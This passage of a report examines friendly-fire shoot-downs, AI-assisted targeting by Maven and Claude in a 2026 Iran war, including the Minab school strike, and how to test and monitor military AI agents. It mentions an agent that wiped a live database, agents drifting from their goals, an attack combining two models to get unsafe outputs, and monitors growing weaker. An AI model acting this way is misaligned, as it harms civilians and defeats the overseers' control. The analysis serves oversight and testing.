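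| Cause | Tornado, 2003 | F/A-18, 2003 | *Gettysburg*, 2024 | Test that could expose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Descent fitted broad missile criteria | Interference created a false missile | Crew took unknown jets for cruise missiles | Friendly flight paths and radar interference |
| Identification | Jet's IFF silent, battery lacked Mode 1 codes | Unclear | Ship's IFF failed intermittently | Disabling each part of IFF in turn |
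| Shared tracks | Only a relayed radio link | Three posts made the same mistake | Link 16 unreliable | Several units together, with links cut |
| Training | Little practice with false alarms | Order misjudged the firing mode | Little time with the carrier group | Unscripted trials with ordinary crews |
| Time | About one minute | Very short | Two launches in about a minute | Timed decisions, including orders to stop |

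Testers could have found the Tornado's classification problem before the war by switching off an aircraft's IFF, having it descend towards a battery as if returning to base, and checking how the computer classified it. They could have done this in simulation, without a live missile. Counting mistakes in ordinary flights would have been far less efficient and probably would not have revealed the problem. At one shoot-down per 20,500 flights, an exercise with 1,000 friendly flights would have had about a 5% chance of producing at least one.

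The false ballistic missile would have been harder to find in testing than the confusion over "ready". A battery tested alone may never encounter the interference that produced the false missile, so testers would need other transmitters nearby. The confusion over "ready" did not depend on a rare radar fault, so a team could have looked for it by listing every combination of launcher state and firing mode and asking crews what each order would do.

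Exercises had already exposed the weakness of Mode 4, but nobody acted on the results. To find the Tornado's silent power failure, engineers would have had to cut power to each part of the equipment and check for a cockpit warning. Intermittent faults like *Gettysburg*'s take longer to appear. If a fault shows up on average once in 50 hours, an eight-hour test has about a 15% chance of catching it, while a 48-hour exercise has about a 62% chance. Crews therefore also need a display that warns them when IFF stops working in service.

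Before fielding, testers could not have predicted that one battery's communications equipment would still be in transit when war began, but they could have cut a battery's communications links and measured how many more friendly aircraft its crew misidentified. A commander could then have decided whether to let an isolated battery fire at any target, only at ballistic missiles, or not at all.

Training is the hardest of these causes to test in advance, because the crews in trials may be more practised than those who go to war. Hawley observes that specialists can predict what kinds of errors people will make with automation much better than when or how often they will make them. Such predictions are enough to design a trial but not to calculate an accident rate. Hawley also notes that the Pentagon leaves most evaluation until a design is nearly complete, when there is rarely time or money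 to change it.

More time would not have helped every crew. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about three times the 20 seconds available to a Phalanx supervisor, but little information to act on. Waiting longer would probably have saved the jet, because it was about to change course, which would have given the crew new evidence. If it had really been an anti-radiation missile, the same wait could have killed the crew. A trial of longer waits therefore has to include real threats as well as friendly aircraft.

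### What investigators leave uncounted

Commanders order investigations after something goes wrong. Investigators can list the conditions that preceded an accident, but they seldom count how often the same conditions preceded a correct decision. Without that count, it is hard to tell how dangerous each condition was.

The Defense Science Board's public summary gives no IFF failure rate, and the full report is classified, so outsiders cannot work out how dangerous an IFF failure was for coalition aircraft in 2003. If IFF failed on 400 of the 41,000 coalition flights, the Tornado would be one loss among 400 flights with failed IFF. If it failed on 8,000, the loss rate would be 20 times lower.

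The error rate also depends on the period chosen. On the night of the *Gettysburg* accident, the carrier group shot down two cruise missiles and two attack drones, according to TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)*. If those were its only other engagements, two of its six targets were friendly. But that night is in the record because of the accident. Over the previous 14 months, Houthi forces had tried to attack Navy ships and aircraft more than 200 times. Calculating a fair error rate would require the number of engagements in the whole campaign, including misses, and the number of friendly aircraft that crews did not fire on.

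Near misses are especially easy to overlook. *Gettysburg*'s targeting of a third jet came to light because investigators were already examining the other two. Hawley cites only anecdotes for Patriot's close calls in the 1991 Gulf War. If operators usually catch a system's mistakes, the unrecorded near misses are evidence in favour of human supervision. They may also show that the system makes far more mistakes than those that end in shoot-downs.

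Secrecy and delay further limit the evidence. According to the Public Accounts Committee's *Twenty-First Report*, the British inquiry took 12 months, partly because investigators had difficulty getting US technical data in a usable format. The Navy redacted many of its conclusions about *Gettysburg*. Toropin (2026), in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*, reports that the Pentagon will replace "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting", so anyone compiling these cases will have to search for both terms.

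Air-defence units could log every track, whether or not anyone fired, and compare the logs with flight records afterwards. This would provide the missing figures on how often the computer classified a friendly aircraft as a threat and how often the crew corrected it. Flight records would identify most friendly aircraft even in wartime, although some enemy tracks would remain uncertain.

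## The record of AI-assisted targeting in war

Military staff who plan attacks on buildings usually have more time to decide than air-defence crews. In the 2026 war against Iran, however, the United States used AI to find and attack buildings much faster than before. Officials have published figures for the speed and scale of this targeting, but not for its error rate.

### How Maven turns sensor data into targets

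The main software is the Maven Smart System. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to bring AI to its forces, beginning with the search of drone video. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir stepped in. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how a target moves through the system:

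1. Maven puts satellite images, drone video, radar data, intercepted signals and documents on one map. In 2024 US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources.
2. Image-recognition models draw a yellow box around each object that may be a target.
3. Analysts review the labels and are responsible for validating them.
4. A user selects a target, and the software ranks the aircraft or weapons that could attack it by time, distance and fuel.
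5. The user orders the strike from the same screen and watches the sensor feeds to see its effects.

Anthropic's Claude, a language model, lets analysts ask questions in ordinary English and can look for patterns across thousands of detections. Accounts differ on how close it came to choosing targets in Iran. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude "does not directly create targets" but helps identify points of interest. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The accounts may differ partly in wording, since a point of interest becomes a target once an officer approves it.

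People check the AI's labels and order the strikes. But a target can also come from an intelligence agency's files, and an analyst can't tell whether a file is right about who uses a building by confirming that the building appears in an image.

### Figures for speed, staffing and accuracy

Most of the wartime figures come from people responsible for the system or the campaign. Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a House subcommittee that Maven and a related data platform had cut targeting times "from days into seconds" (*Written Statement for the Record*, 2026). Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) quotes a similar claim by Admiral Brad Cooper, the US commander in the war.

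| Date | Figure | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2023–24 | About 20 people matched a targeting cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war | Assessment of Army exercises, quoted by CSIS |
| May 2025 | More than 20,000 users | Press reports, cited by CSIS |
| 28 February 2026 | Over 1,000 targets struck in 24 hours, ten times what was possible before Maven | Think-tank account by CSIS |
| March 2026 | Processes cut from hours or days to seconds | Official claim by Cooper |
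| 14 May 2026 | Upwards of 13,000 targets struck, more than 50,000 users | Official claim by Stanley |

The speed figures measure different things, and none gives the time a person spent examining one target. Stanley also testified that the time needed to "synchronize targeting" in the Middle East fell from weeks to hours, not seconds. At 1,000 targets in 24 hours, US forces attacked one about every 86 seconds, but many staff could have worked in parallel and prepared targets before the war.

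Suppliers' figures need similar care. CSIS estimated that Maven had about 80,000 users, based on Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. Stanley's figure suggests slower growth, unless the two counted users differently.

On accuracy, Stanley said only that advanced AI can search large amounts of data faster "and often more accurately, than any analyst alone". In February 2024 Bloomberg reported that, according to the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, Maven correctly identified tanks about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for people, and that Maven's rate fell below 30% in snow. The models have probably improved since then. But even perfect identification of tanks would not have helped at a school, where the question was who used the building.

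The best argument for Maven is that it gives analysts time to think. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded the project, said in March 2026 that staffs used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. If software does the collecting, a commander can use the hours saved to check each target more carefully or to attack more targets. The tenfold increase on the first day suggests that at least some of that time went into attacking more targets.

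### The strike on the school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in south-eastern Iran. Just Security describes three strikes and attributes them to Tomahawk cruise missiles, which no country in the conflict other than the United States is known to operate. Video that the investigative group Bellingcat geolocated shows a Tomahawk hitting the naval base next door that day.

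Counts of the dead in the Minab school strike differ. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults were killed. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *US School Attack Findings Show Need for Reform, Accountability* (2026) gives the Iranian authorities' figure of at least 175. Human Rights Watch researchers also matched some names on casualty lists with details on body bags and caskets.

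The school had its own website and stood less than 100 yards from a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, cited by Air Force Times, found that the building was inside the base's perimeter until a wall separated the two sometime between 2013 and 2016. Anyone who still treated the building as part of the base had missed a change made at least nine years earlier.

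Most of what is known about the official inquiry comes from unnamed officials. One told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately of a strike on the school site. Cohen reported for CNN, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, that within a week the first two stages of a standard damage assessment indicated that the United States was responsible. On 11 March the New York Times published the preliminary finding that the United States was at fault. CNN's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* reported that Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated information supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. A source also told The Washington Post (2026) that the target list probably contained an intelligence error.

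The Pentagon then handed the case to a general from outside Central Command, who reportedly submitted findings in April. By early July, nobody had ordered the third stage of the damage assessment, in which analysts review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. Cohen's sources called this unprecedented for such a noteworthy strike. A US official replied that the general's inquiry was meant to replace that stage, and that the delay came from failures going back years that needed further examination. President Trump said, "I don't think there can be a conclusive report". In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the Pentagon would withhold the findings until after the November midterm elections. The findings were still unpublished on 23 October.

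Later reports suggest that the military had the means to catch the mistake. An intelligence analyst noticed changes at the Minab site years before the strike, but investigators found that others missed the analyst's note and that the relevant computer systems did not exchange data, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays CNN's finding that the target-development platform displayed alerts to re-verify old intelligence. Three sources said senior commanders bypassed the alerts for "expediency". If that is true, it bears directly on the law-of-war requirement that an attacker do everything feasible to verify a target.

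### Whether AI contributed

No public evidence shows that an AI model mistook the school for a military building. The New York Times reported in March that investigators had considered whether AI models or other data tools were to blame. Sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people working from old data. However, according to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported in October that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. The same month, the retired general David Petraeus gave his own view, not a finding of the inquiry, that AI had helped with targeting but a human had probably made the final decision.

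These accounts can all be true. If Maven read an old file that labelled the building as part of a naval base, it could have recommended the building as a target without any error in its models, and an officer could then have approved it. It would be fair to call that a human error, but the software would still have presented a bad record to an officer who was in a hurry.

The pace of the campaign may have mattered more than any one recommendation. Iran's navy had not historically been a top priority for the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to the New York Times, but Trump made it one of the war's main targets. A staff that can attack ten times as many targets will rely more on files that analysts have neglected. If 1% of the entries are wrong, 100 strikes would include one error on average, and 1,000 would include ten, even though the software had not made any entry less accurate. Minab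 is weak evidence for this, however, because commanders without Maven might have put the base on a shorter list and used the same old file.

AI might also have prevented the strike. Semafor notes that satellite images showed the new walls and a separate entrance, and a program that compares old and new images could have flagged both. Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026). But more alerts may change little if commanders bypassed the existing ones.

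A firmer safeguard is possible here because software can check the age of a file. Runtime assurance cannot determine whether a building is a school, but a simple program could withhold coordinates until someone had checked the site against an image from the past month. If each check took 30 minutes, 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, so finishing in a day would require about 63 analysts working eight-hour shifts. Planners could do much of this work in advance if their own side were starting the war.

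Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reports on a bipartisan bill that would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source for the first five years after enactment. Missile defences would be exempt. The rule would guard against a model inventing a target, but the Defense Intelligence Agency's outdated file could count as a non-AI source. To prevent another Minab, the second source would also have to be recent and independent of the first.

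### The September hearing and the Pentagon's position

Witnesses told a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, Oliverio reported. This appears to have been the hearing that the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a House body, announced in *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*. The five witnesses it listed were from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the University of Massachusetts Boston and a governance institute, and none represented the Pentagon.

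One of those organisations, Human Rights Watch, had set out the reasoning in June. Its *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that control is meaningful only if a system's speed and scale stay within its users' "cognitive capacities", and that life-and-death decisions must not become automatic in practice. The experiments on automation bias support part of this argument, since people often changed their answers to follow bad advice.

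The Pentagon generally maintains that people already make these decisions. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Senate Armed Services Committee on 30 April, "We follow the law and humans make decisions", according to the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'* (2026). Cooper had said in March that humans would always decide what to shoot and when. Both statements came months before the hearing where witnesses argued that a person can approve a strike without controlling it, so neither was a response to that argument.

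If the reports are right, people overrode the software's warnings in the Minab case, so deference to a machine was not the main problem. But the case doesn't support the Pentagon's position either, because human decisions were supposed to be the safeguard.

Congress has had trouble judging the matter for itself. NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don't Know How AI Is Being Used* found that the committee's leaders did not know how the military was using AI against Iran. Representative Rob Wittman, a committee member, was nevertheless confident that a human was in the loop. In November, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) was still listing what lawmakers should ask about AI targeting and the protection of civilians.

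### Israel's systems in Gaza

Accounts of Israel's war in Gaza give more detail about human review, but the facts are more sharply disputed. Yuval Abraham's April 2024 article in +972 Magazine, which the Lantos commission added to its hearing record, relied on unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They described a system called Lavender that marked people as suspected militants, as many as 37,000 early in the war. Another system, the Gospel, recommended buildings as targets, and a third, Where's Daddy?, alerted officers when a marked person had entered the family home.

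According to Abraham's sources, officers often spent about 20 seconds on each person Lavender marked, mainly to confirm that the target was male. At that rate, one officer could review all 37,000 people in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. The sources also said that a check of several hundred names had found Lavender right about 90% of the time. If the same rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people were wrongly marked as linked to a militant group. The 10% error rate does not measure how often strikes killed the wrong person, because the army did not attack everyone on the list, and many strikes also killed relatives and neighbours.

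The Israeli military rejected this account. It denied using AI to identify terrorist operatives or predict who was one, and described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently and verify that an attack would be lawful. Responsible Statecraft calls the approvals "rubber-stamping", and Amnesty International USA argues that such systems dilute human responsibility and make attacks appear objective.

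The two accounts conflict on what the software did and on what officers did with it. A rule requiring independent examination does not show that anyone had time for it, but a few officers' recollections cannot establish how the whole army worked. Timestamps showing when each officer opened and closed a file would settle much of the argument, but the public has no such logs for Gaza or Iran.

### What wartime records leave out

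War reports are good evidence of the pace and scale of AI-assisted targeting. They can also prove that a particular failure is possible, as the Minab school strike did for the use of outdated files. But, like accident investigations, they cannot establish an error rate without a count of all the strikes and what they hit. One school known to have been hit among 13,000 targets therefore does not mean that the error rate was one in 13,000. The school strike could be documented through the school's website, grieving families and video of the attack, while a mistaken strike on an isolated house might never reach a journalist. Laboratory accuracy cannot supply the missing error rate either, since even a very accurate classifier can raise mostly false alarms when real targets are rare.

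The military sometimes cannot say which strikes used AI, so strikes with and without it cannot be compared. Tech Policy Press' *AI warfare is outpacing our ability to control it* reports that when the Pentagon was asked about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, it said it could not determine whether AI had played a part.

Four kinds of record would make such a comparison possible:

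| Record | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Every recommendation, with its sources and their dates | How often the software proposes wrong or outdated targets |
| Time spent on each review, and the evidence opened | Whether people examined the target or only approved it |
| Rejections and overridden warnings, with reasons | Which errors people caught and which safeguards they bypassed |
| The assessed outcome of each strike | How many approved targets were wrong |

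The records are much more useful together. Suppose software recommends 10,000 targets and reviewers reject 400. Later assessment finds that 250 of the rejected targets were wrong, as were 100 of the 9,600 that forces attacked. The software's error rate was 3.5%, and reviewers caught 71% of its errors but also rejected 150 sound targets. Someone who counted only bad strikes would find an error rate of about 1% and might mistake it for the software's own.

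Assessors could estimate the error rate from a random sample of strikes. If they examined 1,000 of the 13,000 and found 30 wrong targets, the rate for the campaign would probably lie between 2% and 4%, or roughly 250 to 530 wrong targets. The sample must be random because an inquiry that starts from complaints will overcount errors in places with good telephone coverage and undercount them elsewhere. Assessment also requires staff whose job is to look for mistakes. Amnesty International USA's *Inspector General's Report Finds Pentagon Is Violating U.S. Law* (2026) argues that the Pentagon has been dismantling its measures against civilian harm.

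Armed forces can already store large amounts of battlefield data when they have a use for it. Ukraine trains targeting models on real combat data in Delta, its command-and-control system, according to cep's *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI*. Such data could also help audit a model if an independent party labelled what each target turned out to be. Attack drones that guide themselves in the last seconds are harder to audit because the explosion destroys their images unless they transmit them first. Jamming, one of the main reasons to let drones guide themselves, can also block that transmission.

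Even complete logs would not show what would have happened without AI, but exercises can come closer. Organisers could give the same files, some of them years out of date, to teams with Maven and teams without it, then count the wrong targets each group approved. Half the teams in each group should have to produce ten times as many targets as the other half, to separate the effect of the software from the effect of the pace.

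## Testing AI agents before fielding and monitoring them in service

In Maven, a person selects a target before the software ranks the weapons that could attack it. Agent Network, which the US Defense Department launched on 25 June 2026, starts earlier in the kill chain. Its AI agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options "within seconds", according to the department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. The department's AI office leads the project with the Pacific, Southern and European Commands. The project builds on work by Palantir and by Lumbra, whose software coordinates agents. Perez, a MeriTalk reporter, writes that the first uses involve military decision-making and predictive targeting, and that units are meant to share one network instead of each building its own tools.

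The department says that the agents do not select or strike targets by themselves and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. If a person selects each target, Directive 3000.09 does not require senior officials to review the network first. The remaining assurance is then the department's own promise of "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" throughout development and fielding. The announcement gives no maximum error rate for the agents and does not identify who will judge the results.

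In May, Stanley told Congress that GenAI.mil, the department's general AI platform, had deployed more than 60,000 agents, including some that look up laws for staff. A defence intelligence official outside the Agent Network programme called tracking every agent's performance a major challenge and governing them all nearly impossible, according to Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026).

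Specialists also disagree about what agents can do reliably. Vishal Sikka, a former head of the software company SAP, argued in 2025 that a language model performs a limited amount of computation for each word or word fragment, so it will make things up when a task needs more. That limit applies to what the model works out alone, but an agent can hand a long calculation to an ordinary program. Illia Pashkov, founder of SINT Labs, told Defense One that agents had done weeks of analysts' work in an afternoon, but that one company's agent had wiped a live database.

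### How a test supports a claim

An assurance case sets out claims about a system, the evidence for them, and the argument that connects the two. For an agent that looks for missile trucks, the claim might be that no more than 3% of its proposals are wrong in open desert. The evidence might be 1,000 checked proposals from an exercise. The argument would have to include reasons to believe that the exercise resembled the coming campaign and that the agent would behave the same way in the field.

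*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) concludes that, for AI agents, the weak part is the argument that test results predict behaviour in service. (Command and control is the exercise of a commander's authority over forces.) Testers can collect sound data and satisfy every procedure, yet have little reason to expect the agent to behave as it did in the tests.

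The researchers screened 26 documents, mainly from American, British and NATO bodies, and extracted 240 testing practices. They counted a practice only if the source made clear what testers examine, at which stage and against what criterion. They then identified the assumptions about the system that each practice depends on, keeping only those the description stated or directly implied. About a dozen interviews with specialists helped them interpret the results. The researchers found eight assumptions in four groups and concluded that agents weaken all of them.

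| Group | What testers assume | How an agent weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | Behaviour falls into classes, and a few examples can represent each | It combines its tools into actions that nobody listed |
| Specifiability | Testers can specify the inputs | It decides which sources to query |
| Specifiability | The connected systems are known before fielding | Its set of tools, data feeds and other agents can grow afterwards |
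| Stability | Repeated trials sample one stable process | A small early difference changes every later step |
| Stability | Results stay valid until someone declares a change | Its memory changes its behaviour while the software version stays the same |
| Stability | The objective is fixed | It reorders priorities as events unfold |
| Composability | Tests of the parts predict the behaviour of the whole | One agent's free-form output becomes another's input |
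| Supervisability | A person can understand the system and stop it in time | It produces more to watch and leaves less time to intervene |

Ordinary software and earlier AI already strain some of these assumptions. Agents strain them further because the whole sequence of queries, tool calls and memories leading to an answer matters. An agent that chooses among ten actions at each of ten steps has ten billion possible paths.

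### An agent that chooses its own sensors

In one of the paper's scenarios, an agent maintains the shared picture of the sea for a group of warships. It can query surface radar, surveillance aircraft, submarines' acoustic sensors and allied reports, and it picks the sources it calculates will best fill the gaps in the picture. Because the agent both identifies the gaps and decides how to fill them, the completeness of the picture depends partly on the agent being tested.

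Suppose 20 vessels are in an area, and an AI agent sends its sensors to the locations of only 15 and identifies all 15 correctly. If testers compare the agent's picture of the area only with the data it collected, it scores 100%, even though it found only 75% of the vessels. In an exercise, the organisers know where every vessel is and can calculate the 75% figure. In service, a commander could keep one sensor on a search pattern that the agent does not control, then count the vessels that this sensor finds and the agent missed.

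The agent's choices also make it harder to explain a bad result. If its errors double at night, darkness may have degraded the sensors, or the agent may have switched to worse ones. Testers could tell these explanations apart by running trials by day and by night, each with and without restricting the agent to a fixed list of sensors. If errors still double at night with the fixed list, the agent's choices are not the main cause.

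### Two reallocations in the same test category

A common test method sorts an agent's behaviour into classes and tries a few examples from each. An agent that recommends how to use military units might propose moving a maintenance unit from one support area to another. It might also propose reassigning the unit that screens the main attacking force one hour before the attack, which would leave that force exposed at its most vulnerable moment. Both proposals are unit reassignments, so a tester could put them in the same class, try only the harmless one and approve the whole class.

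A larger sample can still miss rare, dangerous reassignments. If one reassignment in 200 is as dangerous as the second, a random sample of 50 has a 78% chance of containing none like it. Testers would do better to sort proposals by their consequences, such as who depends on the unit and how soon they will need it. That requires a commander to say beforehand which reassignments the agent may propose or carry out. Richard and colleagues point out that an agent will otherwise use whatever authority its tools give it, even if nobody explicitly granted it.

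### Changes that leave the software version alone

When a new officer takes over the watch, the ship's agent passes on its picture of the sea. Its memory does not distinguish observations, such as a radar contact at a certain position, from inferences, such as "probably a fishing boat", so the new officer may mistake a guess from the previous night for a sighting. After a month, the memory holds material that was absent during testing, but nothing triggers a new test because the version number has not changed. Engineers could freeze the memory to keep the test results valid, but the agent could then no longer carry a current picture from one watch to the next, which is why the navy wanted the agent.

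An agent's goals can also shift unnoticed. An agent that coordinates several headquarters may move fuel from one brigade to another because new intelligence justifies it, or because it has misread the commander's intent. The order is the same either way, so testers have to examine what led to it. Researchers have proposed measures of goal drift, but none is standard yet.

A group of agents can fail even if each member passes its tests. In a planning scenario from Richard and colleagues, separate agents model supplies, strikes and intelligence collection. Each produces a valid plan, but the plans may assume different timelines, so the fault appears only when another agent combines them. Security can fail in a similar way. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt in which an attacker who combined two supposedly safe language models got unsafe outputs 43% of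 the time. When attacked individually, the models complied less than 3% of the time. This result is a good reason to attack the whole group of agents in tests, although 43% is not an estimate for a military network because the attacker chose that combination deliberately.

### Narrower claims that testers may be able to support

The paper concludes that the public record does not support a broad claim such as "this agent is safe for command and control", and it sets out ten narrower claims that an assurance case might support if the test methods mature. Four of them are examples of what a commander could reasonably ask for.

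A navy could approve an agent for a bounded mission, such as recommending sensor queries in one sea area using four named sources. Developers of self-driving cars similarly specify the roads, weather and speeds for which they designed a car, then sample tests from within those limits. Unlike those developers, a navy faces an enemy who will look for conditions outside the tested limits. Even so, the limits define a range of conditions for testers to sample, and they give a commander a reason to switch the agent off when the ships leave the area.

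Testers could judge whether an agent's steps were correct as well as its final answer. An agent might propose the right truck as a target after misreading the date of an image and skipping a required check. It would pass a test that scores only the answer, but the same mistakes could lead it to a wrong target the next day. To check the steps, testers could write conditions on the order of events, such as "the agent opened an image from the past hour before it proposed a target". A computer can check such a condition in every run, even when the agent words its answers differently.

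Other conditions are harder to write, so developers often use a second language model to grade the agent's path. Richard and colleagues report that, in the first comparison of these automated judges with expert annotations, none performed well across all types of task. Altering an agent's written reasoning but not its actions raised the judges' false-positive rates by up to 90%. The researchers think such judges are better suited to exploring results and deciding which runs people should examine than to certifying an agent.

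For actions with serious consequences, engineers can write executable constraints, a form of runtime assurance in which a separate program checks each proposed action before it reaches a tool. Each constraint must be precise enough for the program to check, such as "do not reassign a screening unit within six hours of an attack without the commander's approval" rather than "protect the main attack." This rule would have blocked the dangerous reallocation regardless of the reasoning that produced it. The rule relies on an accurate list of which units are screening and when the attack begins, so the agent should not be able to edit that list.

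Finally, testers can measure variation between runs by repeating a task with the same model, tools and starting memory, and recording how much the agent's steps and results differ. Average scores hide this variation. For example, two agents might each succeed in 90% of runs across 100 tasks. The first always fails the same ten tasks, so testers can tell commanders not to use it for those. The second has a 10% chance of failing any task on each run, independent of other runs. Over five runs of every task, the first agent succeeds all five times on 90 tasks, and the second on about 59 (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59).

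Measuring this takes many runs. By the 3/*n* rule, 30 runs of a task without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate as high as 10%. Running 100 tasks 30 times each means 3,000 runs, which would take 250 hours at five minutes per run, though computers can do many at once. Without repeated runs, testers can mistake normal variation for progress. According to research that the paper cites, the effects reported for seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents were smaller than the normal variation between runs.

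### How far the review reaches

The review describes what armed forces and their advisers have published. Secret programmes may have solved some of these problems, and experienced testers may have useful methods they never wrote down. Most of the documents come from the United States, Britain and NATO. The interviewees were chosen through personal relationships, which could favour people with similar concerns.

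The finding that agents weaken all eight assumptions is inferred from the properties of agents and descriptions of test methods, without any tests. It therefore doesn't measure how often, or how badly, a test result will mislead a commander, which depends on the agent's design. A navy that gave an agent four fixed sources and erased its memory after every watch would preserve several of the assumptions but would make the agent less useful. Many of the proposed remedies come from recent preprints or other industries, and nobody has validated them in command and control.

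The paper also leaves supervisability unresolved, because evidence about it has to come from experiments with people. It warns that until there are criteria for how much awareness and time an operator needs to intervene, the promise of human oversight rests on an operator being present, not on evidence that the operator exercises control.

### Checking an agent in service

Some of the missing evidence can come only from use, so the decision to field an agent has to remain open to revision. Richard and colleagues describe methods for this, several borrowed from industries such as aviation and medicine. For the warships' agent, these methods could be combined as follows.

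The first step is to field the agent in stages, as with a weapon. It would start in the background, then make suggestions, and later act by itself. But a background trial in which sailors choose the sensors gives little evidence about the picture the agent would build if it chose them. Good results at one stage justify trying the next under supervision, but that stage still needs its own tests.

The ship then monitors the agent's behaviour by recording each query, tool call and memory the agent uses, with the source and time of each. Most existing monitoring detects changes in the data entering a system, so it can miss an agent that receives the same kinds of data as before but has begun to use them differently.

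One way to detect such a change is to compare how the agent divides its queries among sources. Suppose that during testing it sent 50% to surface radar, 30% to aircraft and 20% to allied reports, and that the shares are now 80%, 15% and 5%. The Jensen-Shannon divergence turns the difference into a single number:

½ Σ *p* log₂(*p* ÷ *m*) + ½ Σ *q* log₂(*q* ÷ *m*)

Here *p* is a source's old share, *q* is its new share, *m* is the average of the two, and Σ means the sum over all sources. The result is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. In this example it is about 0.08. Whether that matters depends on the earlier measurements of variation. If identical runs usually differ by 0.1, the change is unremarkable, but if they usually differ by 0.01, someone should investigate.

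An agent's behaviour may change without a fault, for example because bad weather has grounded the aircraft. The ship therefore also needs to detect drift in the agent's error rate. This takes more data than a busy crew may expect, for example when the share of wrong identifications has doubled from 3% in testing to 6%.

| Identifications checked | Alarm sounds at | Chance of a false alarm if the rate is still 3% | Chance of catching a rise to 6% |
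|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 errors | 3% | 39% |
| 1,000 | 41 errors | 3% | More than 99% |

A monitor that keeps updating its baseline can miss slow drift. If an alarm sounds only when the error rate rises by more than one percentage point in a month, the rate could rise by half a point every month, from 3% to 9% in a year, without triggering it. The ship should also compare the agent's performance with a fixed baseline from its original tests.

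When an alarm sounds, investigators can replay the recorded inputs and change one thing at a time. If the agent behaves normally after they remove one item from its memory, that item probably contributed to the problem, and they have to correct it everywhere it has spread. For example, if the agent has copied a false identification into a summary and sent it to three other agents, deleting the original leaves four copies. Testers can rehearse this by planting a harmless error, correcting it, and timing how long it takes for every copy to disappear.

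Monitoring may also become less effective as the underlying models improve. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), a December study from the UK AI Security Institute, reports that many of the properties that help monitors catch undesirable behavior in frontier models are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

Engineers can detect gradual changes that trigger no alarm by keeping a copy of the agent exactly as it was when officials approved it and regularly giving both versions a sample of recent inputs. If the software is the same, consistent differences beyond normal variation point to the memory the fielded agent has built up. The comparison does not settle which version is right, since the fielded agent may have learned something useful about local shipping. Someone has to check the cases where the two disagree against the vessels'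 real identities.

Evidence also needs an expiry date, and a named person has to own whatever doubt remains. For the warships' agent, the record might look like this:

| Evidence | When it expires | Owner of the remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Trials in one sea area | The ships leave that area | Task group commander |
| Trials with up to 30 days of memory | The oldest memory passes 30 days | Officer in charge of the agent |
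| Security tests with four data sources | Someone connects a fifth | Network security officer |
| Repeated runs of the current model | The supplier changes the model | Test director |

When an item expires, its owner can order new tests, restrict the agent or accept the risk in writing. Retesting everything after each small update would be slow, so officials could approve some kinds of change in advance, as the US Food and Drug Administration does for medical devices. A new map colour might not need a retest, but a new sensor would.

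Ownership is more practical than the official's remark about governing every agent suggests. Spending an hour reviewing each of 60,000 agents every quarter would take about 115 full-time reviewers. They could spend far more of that time on agents that propose targets than on those that look up laws.

### The case for fielding early

Stanley argues for testing and refining systems in live environments. In his account, older programmes kept troops at a distance from developers and too often delivered tools that were "obsolete upon arrival or solved the wrong problems". Project Maven's engineers instead worked beside analysts and found that good image recognition was not enough because the analysts were switching between eight disconnected screens, a problem that a laboratory test of the image models would not have revealed. Stanley says the war with Iran is validating this approach "in real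 time".

According to Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026), the Army planned to begin fielding and testing agentic tools after an exercise in the spring, and an official said it had no time for "long acquisition pipelines". A real enemy adapts in ways that a red team may not anticipate, so an agent held back until its tests are perfect may be prepared for outdated tactics by the time it is fielded.

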